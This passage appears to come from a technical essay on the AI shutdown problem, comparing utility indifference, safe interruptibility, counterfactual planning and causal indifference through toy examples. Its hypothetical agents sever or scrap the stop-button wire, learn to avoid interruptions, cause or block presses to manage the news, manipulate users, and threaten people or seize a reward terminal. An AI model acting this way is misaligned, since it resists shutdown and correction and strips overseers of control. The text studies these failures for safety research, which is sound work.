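the utility of doing a while Z behaves as it would have done under $\bar a$. This closely resembles $U_{X_d}$ in the definition of an instrumental control incentive. But a path-specific objective holds Z at its default behaviour from the start, so the agent's influence on Z has no effect on its score and the incentive disappears.

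For the wire machine, the protected variable could be the signal's arrival and the default action could be leaving the wire alone. Signals then count as arriving nine times in ten, whatever the machine does. Leaving the wire alone is worth 5.5, and repairing or severing it is worth 0.55 × 10 − 1 = 4.5, so the machine leaves it alone. If the designers protect only the operator's press, which the machine can't influence, severing is still worth 8.9 and the machine severs the wire. A path-specific objective removes the incentive to influence the variables its author protects, so the author has to choose the right ones.

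The designers must also decide what values to fill in for the protected variable. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate how it would evolve under some trustworthy default policy. Where that is impractical, designers can use a rule of thumb for how the variable tends to change, or freeze it at its present value. In each case, the filled-in value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. Beyond a single time step, designers cannot identify path-specific effects of this kind from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or further assumptions about how the world works.

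Removing an agent's incentive to change the protected variable does not stop it from changing that variable as a side effect. For example, a machine might run so loudly that the operator misses an alarm and is less likely to press the button, even though the machine gains nothing from this. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives clumsy handling and even use as a mallet. Nobody has a general way to prove that a system is stable, although one bad case is enough to show that it isn't.

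### The diagram with an imagined request

For the shutdown problem, Carey and Everitt draw the imagined world as a duplicate branch. With the human's imagined utility left out, the two branches are

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U$$

$$h' \to (D_2)_{h'} \to S_{h'} \to R_{h'}.$$

The upper branch shows what really happens. The lower branch shows what would happen if the request had the value h′. Its nodes are copies of D2 and S, and it ends in $R_{h'}$, the reward that the agent maximises. The agent's first action can affect later events on both branches. For example, if the agent builds a subagent at D1, the subagent also exists in the imagined world and may keep running there. But no arrow leads into h′, because its value doesn't depend on anything the agent does.

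If D2 is treated as an ordinary variable, the path test from *Agent Incentives* rules out an instrumental control incentive on the request at D1, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. Arrows lead from H to D2 and on to S and U, but they all stay on the upper branch, where the only utility is the human's, so no path from H reaches $R_{h'}$. The agent may still have an instrumental control incentive on $S_{h'}$, since it can affect whether it would be running in the imagined world.

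For utility indifference, Carey and Everitt set h′ to 1, so the imagined request is always "carry on". That describes the choice at D1 but can't be the whole objective. What the agent does after a real request to stop never happens in a world where the request is always "carry on", so this reward alone would give it no reason to obey. Utility indifference supplies the reason separately, because the agent maximises the shutdown reward $R^S$ once a request arrives. (Causal indifference, a later variant, imagines both requests.)

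This diagram doesn't match the algorithm in the same paper. The diagram sets the request to 1, whereas the algorithm, like the original equations of Soares and colleagues, uses $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1]$, an average over the cases in which the request turns out to be 1. Those cases may differ from the others in whatever caused the request, so the average can differ from the result of setting the request to 1.

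### When the operator watches the work

Suppose a machine can choose an ordinary run or a risky trial. An ordinary run is worth 10, and the operator tosses a coin to decide whether to halt it. The trial goes well with probability 0.1, in which case it is worth 20. Otherwise, the operator halts it. A bad trial would be worth 0 if the operator left it running, and the shutdown reward is also 0.

| First action | Chance that the operator lets it run | Average $R^N$ given H=1 | Average $R^N$ under do(H=1) |
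|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Risky trial | 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 |

Conditioning on H=1 keeps only the trials the operator allowed to continue, and all of those went well. An agent with the standard payment therefore values the trial at 20 and picks it. Setting H=1 by intervention keeps every trial, including the nine in ten that go badly, so the agent then values the trial at 2 and picks the ordinary run.

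The compensation makes this machine choose worse than it would without it. The trial actually produces an average of 2 a day and the ordinary run 5, since the operator halts half of the ordinary runs. A machine that scored 0 when stopped would compare these averages and choose the ordinary run, but it would also have an incentive to disable the button, which is why it needed compensation in the first place. With compensation, the machine receives 20 on each of the nine days in ten when the trial fails and the operator stops it, even though the trial was never going to succeed on those days. It would still value the trial at 20 if the trial succeeded only one time in a million.

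The machine also has an incentive on the request under the formal definition. Suppose it runs the trial, but the requests come by coin toss, as they would for an ordinary run. Half of the time, the trial continues and the machine scores 2 on average. The other half, the operator stops the machine and it scores 20. Its expected score falls from 20 to 11, so it benefited from its influence on the request. Carey and Everitt's claim that indifference methods remove the instrumental control incentive on the instruction is true of their diagram, but does not always hold for their printed algorithm, even with its last line corrected.

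The size of the discrepancy has a simple formula. Write $R^N_1$ for the normal reward that the machine would earn if the operator let it carry on, and $\mathbf{1}_{H=1}$ for a variable that is 1 when the operator does so and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H{=}1;\, a_1] = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid do(H{=}1);\, a_1] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R^N_1,\, \mathbf{1}_{H=1};\, a_1)}{P(H{=}1;\, a_1)}.$$

The covariance measures how closely the operator's decision to let the machine run tracks how well the run would go. For the trial it is 2 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.8. Dividing by 0.1 gives 18, the difference between 20 and 2. For the ordinary run it is zero, because the coin is independent of how well the run would go.

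More generally, conditioning and intervening agree if, once the agent has taken its first action, nothing else influences both the request and the reward. The wire machine meets this condition. The trial breaks it, because its outcome affects both the reward and the operator's decision, which creates the path H ← outcome → $R^N$. H doesn't affect the outcome, but it carries information about it, and the machine opens this path by choosing the trial. A competent operator will stop bad runs more often than good ones, so the covariance will usually be positive, and the payment works best when the operator's decision doesn't depend on the outcome.

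### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues found this flaw in their own construction. In their example, an agent gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can just watch the toss, or first build a tiny arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The agent values just watching at 5. With the arm, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10 and builds it, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

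The same reasoning can give an agent an incentive to prevent a press. If an arm already presses the button on heads, an unpressed button means tails. Leaving the arm in place is worth 0 and removing it is worth 5. The harm is clearer when people take the arm's place. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent has an incentive to modify its programmers if they would shut it down after what it considers very good news. An agent that can't reach its button may commit itself to destructive acts after any disappointing result, so that somebody presses the button in exactly those cases.

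They compare this to evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for promoting "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might do better than conditional reasoning, but leave the matter to future work. It does do better in the coin example, because setting the button to "unpressed" leaves the coin fair. Watching and building the arm are then both worth 5, so the arm isn't worth even a small effort.

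Designers can also correct the compensation itself. They can wait until the operator stops the machine and give it what it would have gone on to earn from that point, rather than setting the amount from the first action alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke do this for their concert robot. A failing trial would have earned nothing more, so it brings no compensation. The expected value of a trial is then 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0 = 2, the same as under intervention.

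But this works only if the calculation includes whatever the operator was reacting to. Suppose the operator can recognise a failing trial, but the formula sets compensation for every stopped trial at 2, the average for all trials. The trial is then worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. The machine still prefers the ordinary run, but it would give up as much as 1.8 to make requests coincide with failures, because the trial would be worth only 2 if the operator stopped it by coin toss.

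Intervening also has a drawback, since it leaves the operator's protection out of the agent's calculation. Suppose the trial succeeds with probability 0.6, a bad trial left running would do damage worth −50, and the operator reliably stops bad trials in time. Under that supervision, the trial yields 12 on average and the ordinary run yields 5, so the trial is the better choice. In the imagined world, nobody stops bad trials, so the trial is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 50 = −8 and the machine turns it down. Conditioning would choose correctly here, but only by luck, since it would value the trial at 20 whatever its chance of success. An agent with a clean cut is too cautious around a competent operator, but that seems better than ignoring the chance of failure.

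### A cut in the learning rule

The payment works only if somebody can calculate the agent's expected rewards. Many systems learn those rewards from experience, which changes when an operator keeps stopping them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half of the time, and when it does, the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Outside work therefore brings 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the operator only meant to keep it dry.

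"Safely Interruptible Agents" models an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour rather than as part of the environment. While the interruption lasts, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as stopping all motion, as if it had decided to do so. The learning rule then has to keep the agent from drawing conclusions from actions it was forced to take.

Whether it does so can depend on a single term. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) for the long-run value of taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward r just received and the estimated value of the next state s′, discounted by a factor γ:

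$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}}).$$

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best action available in the next state, whereas Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes there, which the operator may have forced on it. Sarsa therefore learns the value of actions for an agent that people keep interrupting.

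Orseau and Armstrong show the effect with two states and γ = 1/2. In the first state, the agent can take 0.9 and stay, or take 1 and move to the second state, where it can keep earning 1 at every step. If nobody interrupts, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. An interruption can happen only in the second state, where it forces the agent to take an action that earns 0. If interruptions happen there at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore learns to avoid them by staying in the first state for good, without tampering with a button.

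Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during learning have no lasting effect on the policy it learns. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the condition is that the agent should learn a policy that would collect rewards optimally if nobody ever interrupted it again. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning meets this condition and that Sarsa does not. Sarsa meets it after a small change to its update target, which replaces the action the agent took next with one drawn from its uninterrupted policy. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, describes the general idea roughly as updating after an interruption as if the agent had received exactly the reward it expected.

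So the interruption still controls what the agent does, but its effect on the agent's estimates of value fades as the agent learns. This is closer to intervening than to conditioning. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias. In the risky trial example, deleting the interrupted trials leaves only the successful ones, which average 20. A Q-learner that keeps all of its data, and can tell a failing trial from a good one, would learn that a failing trial earns nothing and value the trial at 2.

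To learn that, the agent has to see some failing trials continue uninterrupted. Orseau and Armstrong therefore require that interruptions sometimes fail to take effect. In one of their schedules, an interruption at step t takes effect with probability 1 − c/log t, for a constant c, which approaches 1 slowly enough for the agent to explore every action in every state. Payments had the same difficulty with requests that were certain to come, but a designer of real equipment may be less willing to accept it here, because the stop button would have to be designed to fail sometimes early in training.

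Their results for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. They prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment. They were unsure whether every kind of learning algorithm allows a simple repair. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one in which the agent can step on a button that disables its interruptions. It lists policy gradient methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly, and Sarsa as not safely interruptible without modification.

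This framework doesn't cover the wire machine because its operator cuts the power, which is an event in the environment. A learner would treat it like any other event that ends its rewards. Orseau and Armstrong also exclude interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as an hour-long stop at 2 a.m. every day. The agent should prepare for these by leaving its work in a safe state, and they think this may need a completely different solution.

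### A cut in the planning model

Designers can also make the cut in the explicit world model that an agent uses for planning. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, distinguishes the real world, where the agent acts and learns, from the "planning world", a model it builds inside its computer. The agent works out the best action in the planning world, then performs it in the real one. Holtman deliberately makes the planning world inaccurate, whereas designers would normally make it as accurate as they could.

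In the real world, pressing a stop button switches the agent into a mode where it does nothing. The planning world has no such mode, so the agent carries on even if somebody presses the button. Effort put into preventing a press therefore adds nothing directly to a plan's value. Because failing trials run to the end in its planning world, this agent would value the risky trial at 2 and choose the ordinary run.

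Holtman's other main example is a terminal through which people can correct the agent's reward function while it runs. Suppose the agent currently gets 1 unit of reward for each paperclip. It can make 10 paperclips, or it can use the terminal to enter a new reward function that gives 10^10000 units per step. If the planning world is accurate, the agent enters the new function. It would also fight people for control of the terminal, even with a 1% chance of winning, because the possible reward is so large. To prevent this, Holtman redraws the planning world so that the arrows to future rewards start from the terminal's present reading instead of its later ones. Entering the new function then adds no reward, so the agent makes paperclips.

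The later readings exist in this planning world and the agent can affect them, but they are "not on a path to value", so by the path test the agent has no incentive to control them. Holtman calls an agent indifferent to a variable if replacing that variable's behaviour with any other would leave the agent's expected utility unchanged. The agent here is indifferent to the later readings in this sense.

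Holtman had earlier built an agent of the same kind with a balancing term in its reward, in the style of Armstrong's payments. The two designs behave identically, but the safety properties that required dense proofs in the earlier version are visible in the new diagram. So a payment and an imagined world can be equivalent if the designer calculates the payment correctly. In an online comment, Holtman describes the 2015 construction of Soares and colleagues as a failed attempt and Armstrong's 2017 design as a correct one.

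Holtman answers the objection that a clever enough agent would notice that the button could keep it from its goal, and would remove the button. The reply is that this objection confuses two agents. Only the agent in the planning world has the goal, and that world has no working button. The real system just carries out the actions that the planning calculation produces. This is a fair answer for a system built as the diagrams describe, as long as the system keeps planning with the altered model.

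Holtman's stop button also cuts the path at a different point than Carey and Everitt's imagined request does. Carey and Everitt set the request itself to "carry on", so nobody in the imagined world asks the agent to stop. In Holtman's planning world, people can ask but the agent ignores them, so it has to plan for the reactions of people who have pressed a button and seen nothing happen. The terminal, which also has no effect in the planning world, causes a similar problem. In Holtman's simulations, the modelled people sometimes attack the agent because they have no working terminal, and this affects the real agent's behaviour in complicated ways.

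The agent's predictions about people can also restore a reason to interfere with the button. An agent that wants paperclips might find that it could get more by threatening everyone who refused to help. If its model predicts that threats work better once people can't reach the stop button, it helps to block the button first. Holtman therefore says that the design removes the direct incentive to control the button but leaves indirect ones, which need separate safeguards.

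Even the terminal is only partly off the causal path to value. The agent has no use for the terminal's future signal, but it could still make paperclips from the terminal's metal. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far away from the factory and keep scrap metal that takes less effort to obtain close to the factory.

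## Why does the agent stop caring whether the button works?

Holtman's paperclip agent might use its terminal as scrap metal. Similarly, suppose the wire machine can pull out the copper wire its stop button depends on and sell it, which adds 1 to its score. A press then gets through only via the backup, with probability 0.02, just as if the machine had cut the wire.

The table below adds this option and, for comparison, shows how the machine would score with the shutdown reward but no payment. As before, $R^S$ is 0 if the machine stops after a press and −100 if it keeps running, and the operator presses the button on half of all days.

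| First action | Average $R^N$ if nobody presses | Average $R^S$ after a press | Expected score without the payment | Payment f | Expected score with the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the old wire | 10 | −10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Repair it | 9 | −1 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Sever it | 9 | −99 | −45 | 108 | 9 |
| Scrap it for copper | 11 | −97 | −43 | 108 | 11 |

Without the compensating term in its score, the machine repairs the wire, because it loses 100 points if it keeps running after a press. But it would also give up as much as 6 points to keep the operator from pressing, since a day without a press is worth 10 and its best plan with presses averages only 4. The compensating term removes this motive to prevent presses, but it also removes the motive to make sure they get through. The machine now scraps the wire, because doing so scores 11 and the alternative scores 10.

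Avoiding shutdown plays no part in this choice, because scrapping the wire would still be worth 11 if the backup transmitted every button press. The ordinary maximiser that scores 0 when stopped would also scrap the wire, raising its expected score from 5.5 to 10.9, but 4.4 of that 5.4 gain would come from avoiding stops.

The wire only carries a press, so its condition can affect the score only on days when somebody presses the button. The compensatory reward is set separately for each first action so that the average score on those days equals the average on days without a press. Scrapping the wire lowers the shutdown reward by 87 and raises the compensatory reward by 88. Repairing it raises the shutdown reward by 9 and lowers the compensatory reward by 10. The wire's condition therefore doesn't affect the machine's average score, and its choice depends only on how much the copper adds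 to the score and how much the repair subtracts. Copper worth a thousandth of a unit would be enough for the machine to scrap the wire. A machine that plans for an imagined world without presses makes the same choice.

### The fault as Soares and colleagues state it

Soares and colleagues prove this for any two first actions. If one brings more normal reward when nobody presses the button, the agent prefers it, no matter how small the gain or how badly the shutdown would then go. Scrapping the wire gains 1 normal reward and loses 87 shutdown reward. If continuing to run after a press lowered the score by a million instead of 100, the loss would be 879,999, and the agent would still scrap the wire.

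Their example is a construction project in which an agent writes the software for its heavy machinery. The agent could make the machinery come to a safe halt when somebody presses the button. But an indifferent agent would not use any time or computing power on this, even if its shutdown reward included a large penalty for machinery that kept going, because the compensation it receives for being shut down would offset that penalty in advance.

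Soares and colleagues think this will be harder to fix than the agent's habit of managing the news, because compensating the agent for a worse shutdown is central to the method. They had asked for an agent that acts exactly like an $R^N$-maximiser until somebody presses the button. Such an agent takes any action that brings a little more $R^N$, even if it destroys the agent's ability to shut down, so the request conflicts directly with their condition on subagents and successors. They add that Armstrong's version of utility indifference avoids this failure, although it still makes agents act as if they held false beliefs. They don't explain how it avoids the failure, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's 2015 paper, where agents give up later values for tiny present gains.

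Carey and Everitt describe the fault more narrowly, saying that an indifferent agent may have no incentive to preserve equipment that it uses only during shutdown. The word "only" matters because equipment with another use can still be worth keeping. Suppose the machine's daily work order came down the same wire as the stop signal, and a day without an order was worth nothing. Scrapping the wire would then be worth 0.02 × 10 + 1 = 1.2, while leaving it alone or repairing it would each be worth 9. The machine would keep the wire, and would repair it if the repair took any less from its payoff.

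### Changing something without needing to

The instrumental control incentive picks out influence that matters to an agent's score. It misses the scrapped wire. Take the machine that plans for a world without presses, and suppose it scraps the wire but signals go on arriving as they did over the old one. Its score stays at 11, so it has no instrumental control incentive on arrival. (With the payment, the machine does have one under the letter of the definition. The payment for scrapping would stay at 108 while most signals got through, and the score would rise to 55.)

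Carey defines a broader notion, the impact incentive, to cover side effects. It compares the value of a variable W under an optimal policy π with its value under some baseline policy π′, given the same random inputs. For a chosen measure of distance δ and a threshold c > 0, there is an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy π satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\delta(W^{\pi},\, W^{\pi'})\,\big] > c.$$

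Let W be whether the signal arrives, and let the baseline be leaving the wire alone. Let δ be 1 on days when W differs from its value under the baseline and 0 otherwise. The signal arrives on 45% of days with the old wire and on 1% of days without it, so scrapping the wire must change W on at least 44% of days. Scrapping is the only optimal action, so the machine has an impact incentive on W at any threshold below 0.44, even though the signal's arrival doesn't affect its score.

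The graphical test is easier to meet than the one for instrumental control. A diagram with a single decision admits an impact incentive on W if and only if the decision has a directed path to W and a directed path to a utility node, and the two paths can be separate. If the decision has no path to W, no policy can change W. If it has no path to any utility node, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so an optimal policy can leave W as it is under the baseline. To show that the two paths are sufficient, Carey reuses the copying model from the instrumental control proof along both paths, so that the best choice sets W to 1 and a baseline of always choosing 0 leaves it at 0.

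In the wire diagram, the cut removes the influence of arrival on the score. The test requires only the arrow from D1 to arrival and the direct arrow from D1 to U, and both remain. The direct arrow now carries the copper as well as the cost of a repair.

The machine's measured impact depends on the baseline. If there were no copper to sell, the machine would leave the wire alone. That would have no impact compared with a baseline of leaving the wire alone, but compared with a baseline of repairing it, the same inaction stops a signal on 5% of days. The definition can therefore count neglect as an impact only if somebody has first decided that maintenance is normal.

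Designers could penalize any departure of a variable from its baseline. Carey points out that this puts the variable back on a path to utility, so the agent again has an instrumental control incentive on it and will try to keep it near the baseline. Carey recommends leaving a variable out of the objective when designers object to manipulation but can accept drift, as with a user's tastes. A penalty suits cases where they know how the variable should behave and want to prevent drift from any cause. A stop button seems to call for a penalty, since its designers know that every press should get through.

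### When is it safe for an agent to ignore something?

Carey says that if designers leave a variable out of an agent's objective, the variable must be robust to unintentional influence, and that when this holds is an open question. Farquhar and colleagues require the same stability of delicate state. They simulate a case without it, in which a system recommends articles to users who become more interested in whatever topics they see. Removing the system's incentive to change users' tastes slowed the drift in those tastes but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

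They suggest that stability may be a reasonable assumption for things that designers can isolate, such as the implementation of a reward function, and for things that already withstand pressure from many sides, such as political views. A stop button in a locked cabinet with its own power supply might qualify. An ageing wire doesn't, because it gets worse even if nobody touches it. If it loses a tenth of its reliability each year, only about one press in three will get through ten years from now, but the machine's score for leaving the wire alone will still be 10 a day.

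A button also takes up material, space and power that an agent might use for something else. An agent with modest projects may never need them. The more of its surroundings an agent can use, the more likely some plan that serves its goals will interfere with the button, and the agent has no reason to avoid that plan.

### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

A recommender can gain clicks by changing its users' opinions. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues proposed to remedy this by scoring the recommender on the clicks that users would have made with their original opinions. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) that an agent with such an objective might go on manipulating people much as before.

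One example is a mobile game whose software chooses opponents for new players and gets a higher score the more those players spend. A beginner who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive sword will conclude that the sword is better and buy it, although a cheaper longsword works just as well. If the software must predict purchases as if the beginner's ranking of the weapons had not changed, it predicts that the beginner will buy the longsword whichever sword the opponent carries, so it gains nothing by choosing an opponent with the expensive one.

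Suppose the item is an equally flashy mace instead of the expensive sword. Watching a skilled opponent teaches the beginner how to use a mace and also makes maces look better. To score this match, the software has to predict what a player would buy after learning to use a mace but without coming to prefer it. Its data contain no such case, because players always gain the skill and the preference together. A model in which players buy what they prefer therefore fits the data no better than one in which they buy what they know how to use. If the software learns the model based on skill, holding the preference fixed doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps promoting the mace. More data might include a few exceptions, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks, but the software would then base its plans for every player on very unusual ones.

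Everitt replied that he and his co-authors agreed that an agent can still influence a variable when it has no control incentive on it. In the next version of their paper, they adopted the longer name "instrumental control incentive" to separate the idea from control as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent could learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties here.

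Holtman defended the method with the example of a recommender that picks a sequence of five posts. Users click on a cat post half of the time. They click on a first panda post 40% of the time, but anyone who does will click on every later panda post. Five panda posts therefore earn an average of 2 clicks, and five cat posts about 0.97. A recommender that ignores its effect on opinions calculates 0.66 clicks for the panda sequence, so it shows cats. Holtman agreed that the method has limits, since users' opinions will change anyway if every available post changes them. He prefers to say that such methods "suppress" an incentive rather than remove it.

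Holtman also criticised Armstrong and Gorman's detailed diagram of the game. In it, the choice of opponent affects spending only through the player's ranking and skill, but an opponent who stole the player's possessions would also raise spending. Designers could protect skill as well as ranking, and then further variables, but each addition would leave the software less able to pursue its goal. Holtman remarked that choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

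The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Everitt and Holtman describe what follows if the agent's causal model is right, whereas Armstrong and Gorman describe what an agent may learn when its data fit two models equally well. The same ambiguity could arise with a stop button. Suppose a learning machine has records of the state of its wire and how long it ran, but not of when anybody pressed the button. Machines with the old wire ran on 55% of days, and machines without a wire ran on 99%. The learner could easily conclude that removing the wire makes a machine run better, and it would remove the wire for that reason, even if its designers had told it to plan as though nobody would ever press the button.

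### Holtman's agents protect their instructions

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) adds a safety layer, based on a compensating utility term, to utility-maximising agents and proves that they then have an "emergent incentive" to protect key parts of that layer. This seems at first to contradict the result of Soares and colleagues.

The running example is a factory that can build ten cars at each step. Before people press a button, a petrol car is worth 2 to the agent and an electric car is worth 1. Afterwards, a petrol car is worth −2 and an electric car is still worth 1. When people press the button, the agent receives the value of continuing under the old goal minus the value of switching to the new one.

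Holtman attributes part of the 2015 result to a modelling choice. Soares and colleagues treat the agent's utility function as something outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the modelled world, where an accident, an intruder or the agent itself could alter it. The agent uses its present reward function to judge what any altered version of itself would do. In one simulation, the agent can change how much it will value petrol cars after the button is pressed. It is indifferent to raising this value from −2 to 0.5, because electric cars would still be the better choice, but it refuses to raise it to 1 or more.

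The reason lies in how Holtman calculates the payment. Write $V_N$ for the value of continuing under the old goal, $V_S$ for what an agent with the intact new goal could earn after the press, and $V_{alt}$ for what an agent with a damaged version would earn, measured by the intact goal. At the moment of the press, the agent with the damaged goal expects

$$V_{alt} - V_S + V_N.$$

If the goal is intact, the first two terms cancel and leave $V_N$. If the goal is damaged in a way that changes behaviour, $V_{alt}$ is smaller than $V_S$ and the agent loses the difference. The compensation is calculated for an undamaged agent, so it doesn't make up for this loss. The compensation in *Corrigibility* does, because it subtracts the shutdown reward the agent expects after the action it actually took.

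This protection covers the agent's instructions for what to do after a press. It doesn't extend to the button or other equipment, because damage to these lowers $V_{alt}$ and $V_S$ together. Holtman's simulations show this limit. When disabling the button reduces production at that step by 1%, the agent leaves the button alone. When disabling it doesn't affect production, the agent is indifferent. When disabling it raises production by 1%, the agent either disables the button or presses it, as in the copper result. In another simulation, a process will shut down electric car production unless the agent prevents this early on by building one fewer car. The agent doesn't prevent it, so after the press it builds electric cars for three steps and then builds nothing.

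Even the protection of the instructions depends on several assumptions. The proof requires some chance that the button is pressed, and it compares actions that are otherwise equally good. The agent must also be able to keep its reward function intact without giving up anything better. When an outsider in the simulation offers 6 extra petrol cars for deleting the payment, the agent accepts. With a penalty of 10,000 for altering the reward function, the offer must reach about 5,000 cars before the agent accepts. But Holtman notes that an agent with such a large penalty might devote a lot of resources to protection against meteorites, and would give in to extortion even when the threat was not very credible.

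The original proof also assumes that the rest of the world behaves the same whichever reward function the agent holds. Without this assumption, the agent can gain by building a device that sabotages electric car production when it detects the intact new goal. The device lowers $V_S$, the amount that the payment subtracts, even if it never actually goes off. Holtman found this loophole while trying to complete the proof, and closed it with a revised payment.

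To stop the agent from disabling the button, Holtman relies on a physical design that makes tampering use more resources than it yields. The agent would then gain nothing by scrapping the button's wire, but the design would not give it a reason to repair the wire when it wears out.

### Does repair belong to the shutdown problem?

Some writers would not count a neglected button as a failure to solve the shutdown problem. Elliott Thornley's statement of the problem, which Thorstad quotes, says that an agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. It doesn't require the agent to repair the button. Thorstad's own version replaces the button with a request and drops the ban on causing one. It also leaves out repair, though he doesn't argue that designers can do without it.

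There is a reasonable case for treating repair separately from stopping when asked. People can look after a button themselves, as they do with fire alarms. It is also hard to say how much maintenance an agent should do, a question that doesn't arise when the demand is only to stop. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

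Others treat maintaining the button as a central requirement. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists wanting to preserve the button as its first requirement, ahead of not preventing or causing a press. Holtman adds a sixth condition to the five of Soares and colleagues, requiring an agent to maintain the sensors and actuators it needs for a minimally successful shutdown. Even these six conditions may not be enough to prevent manipulation. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, says only that a safety layer of this type will "partially, and sometimes fully" suppress the incentive to manipulate the people who correct the agent. Holtman's revised 2019 paper adds that an agent which provably meets all six conditions may still lobby people for other reasons.

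The wire machine fails even if repair is left off the list. Thornley's first condition is about presses, and after the machine scraps its wire, 98 presses in 100 fail to stop it. The machine would pass only if the condition covered just the presses that reach it. Carey and Everitt rule out that reading by defining obedience by whether a request actually leads to shutdown.

The case for separating repair is also much stronger when the machine neglects the wire than when it destroys it. A technician who checked the wire every morning could make up for a machine that never checked it, but a machine that sold the wire would also sell each replacement the technician fitted.

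## Can the cut be placed so that the agent keeps the button working?

A machine that plans only for days when the button isn't pressed has no use for the wire that carries the button's signal. Its designers could instead make it plan for both kinds of day, while giving it nothing to gain from influencing which kind occurs. Carey and Everitt call this causal indifference and credit it to Jessica Taylor. Taylor's short online note, *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (2016), describes the idea and explains why Taylor thought it failed.

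A causally indifferent agent chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid do(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid do(H=0)].$$

The left-hand term is the normal reward the agent would earn if something outside its control set the request to "carry on", and the right-hand term is the shutdown reward it would earn if the request were set to "shut down" in the same way. The agent has to take its first action before it knows the request, so the same action has to work in both cases. Carey and Everitt set the shutdown reward $R^S$ to −k if the agent is still running after a request to stop, and to 0 if it has stopped.

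In the diagram with an imagined request, h′ takes both values instead of only 1. The formula blocks the link from the agent's action to the request and keeps the link from the request to shutdown, so the agent has a reason to make sure a request would work.

### Preparing for either request

For the wire machine, let k be 100 and the imagined request be the operator's press. The shutdown reward now contains only the penalty for continuing to run, so the cost of work on the wire and the price of the copper count only once, in the normal reward.

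| First action | $R^N$ under do(H=1) | Chance that a press fails | $R^S$ under do(H=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the old wire | 10 | 0.1 | −10 | 0 |
| Repair it | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Sever it | 9 | 0.98 | −98 | −89 |
| Scrap it for copper | 11 | 0.98 | −98 | −87 |

The machine repairs the wire, and would scrap it only if the copper were worth more than 97. Unlike the earlier machine that had the shutdown penalty but no payment, it wouldn't give up anything to keep the operator from pressing, because the probability of a press doesn't appear in its objective. It also doesn't choose actions merely because they would be good news, and correctly values the risky trial at only 2 under do(H=1).

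Whether the machine repairs the wire depends on the size of k. The repair costs 1 and saves one press in ten, so it is worth making only if k is more than 10. If k is below about 1.1, the machine goes back to selling the copper. If the wire lost only one press in a thousand, k would have to be above 1,000 to justify the same repair. Carey and Everitt prove that a large enough k produces an obedient agent, given some assumptions about the human and the agent's options.

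The same reasoning applies to subagents as to the wire, because S counts them too. Suppose a machine whose wire works can write a helper program that adds 3 to the utility of a day's running, and connecting the program to the stop button subtracts 0.5. A machine with the standard payment leaves the program unconnected to avoid losing the 0.5. A causally indifferent machine connects it, since an unconnected helper would keep running after every press and incur the penalty of 100.

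Taylor describes a way to build the two imagined worlds out of real ones. A hidden three-sided die lands on side a with a tiny probability ε, on side b with the same probability, and otherwise on a blank side. On a, a concealed mechanism stops the button from going down, however hard anybody pushes. On b, a mechanism pushes the button down by itself. On the blank side, the button works normally. The agent can see whether the button has gone down, but it can't see the die. It scores $qR^N$ if the die lands on a, $(1-q)R^S$ if it lands on b, and nothing if it lands on the blank side. Its expected score is then roughly

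$$\varepsilon\big(q\,\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid do(H=1)] + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[R^S \mid do(H=0)]\big).$$

Pushing the button or guarding it makes no difference in the only worlds that count, so the agent has no reason to do either.

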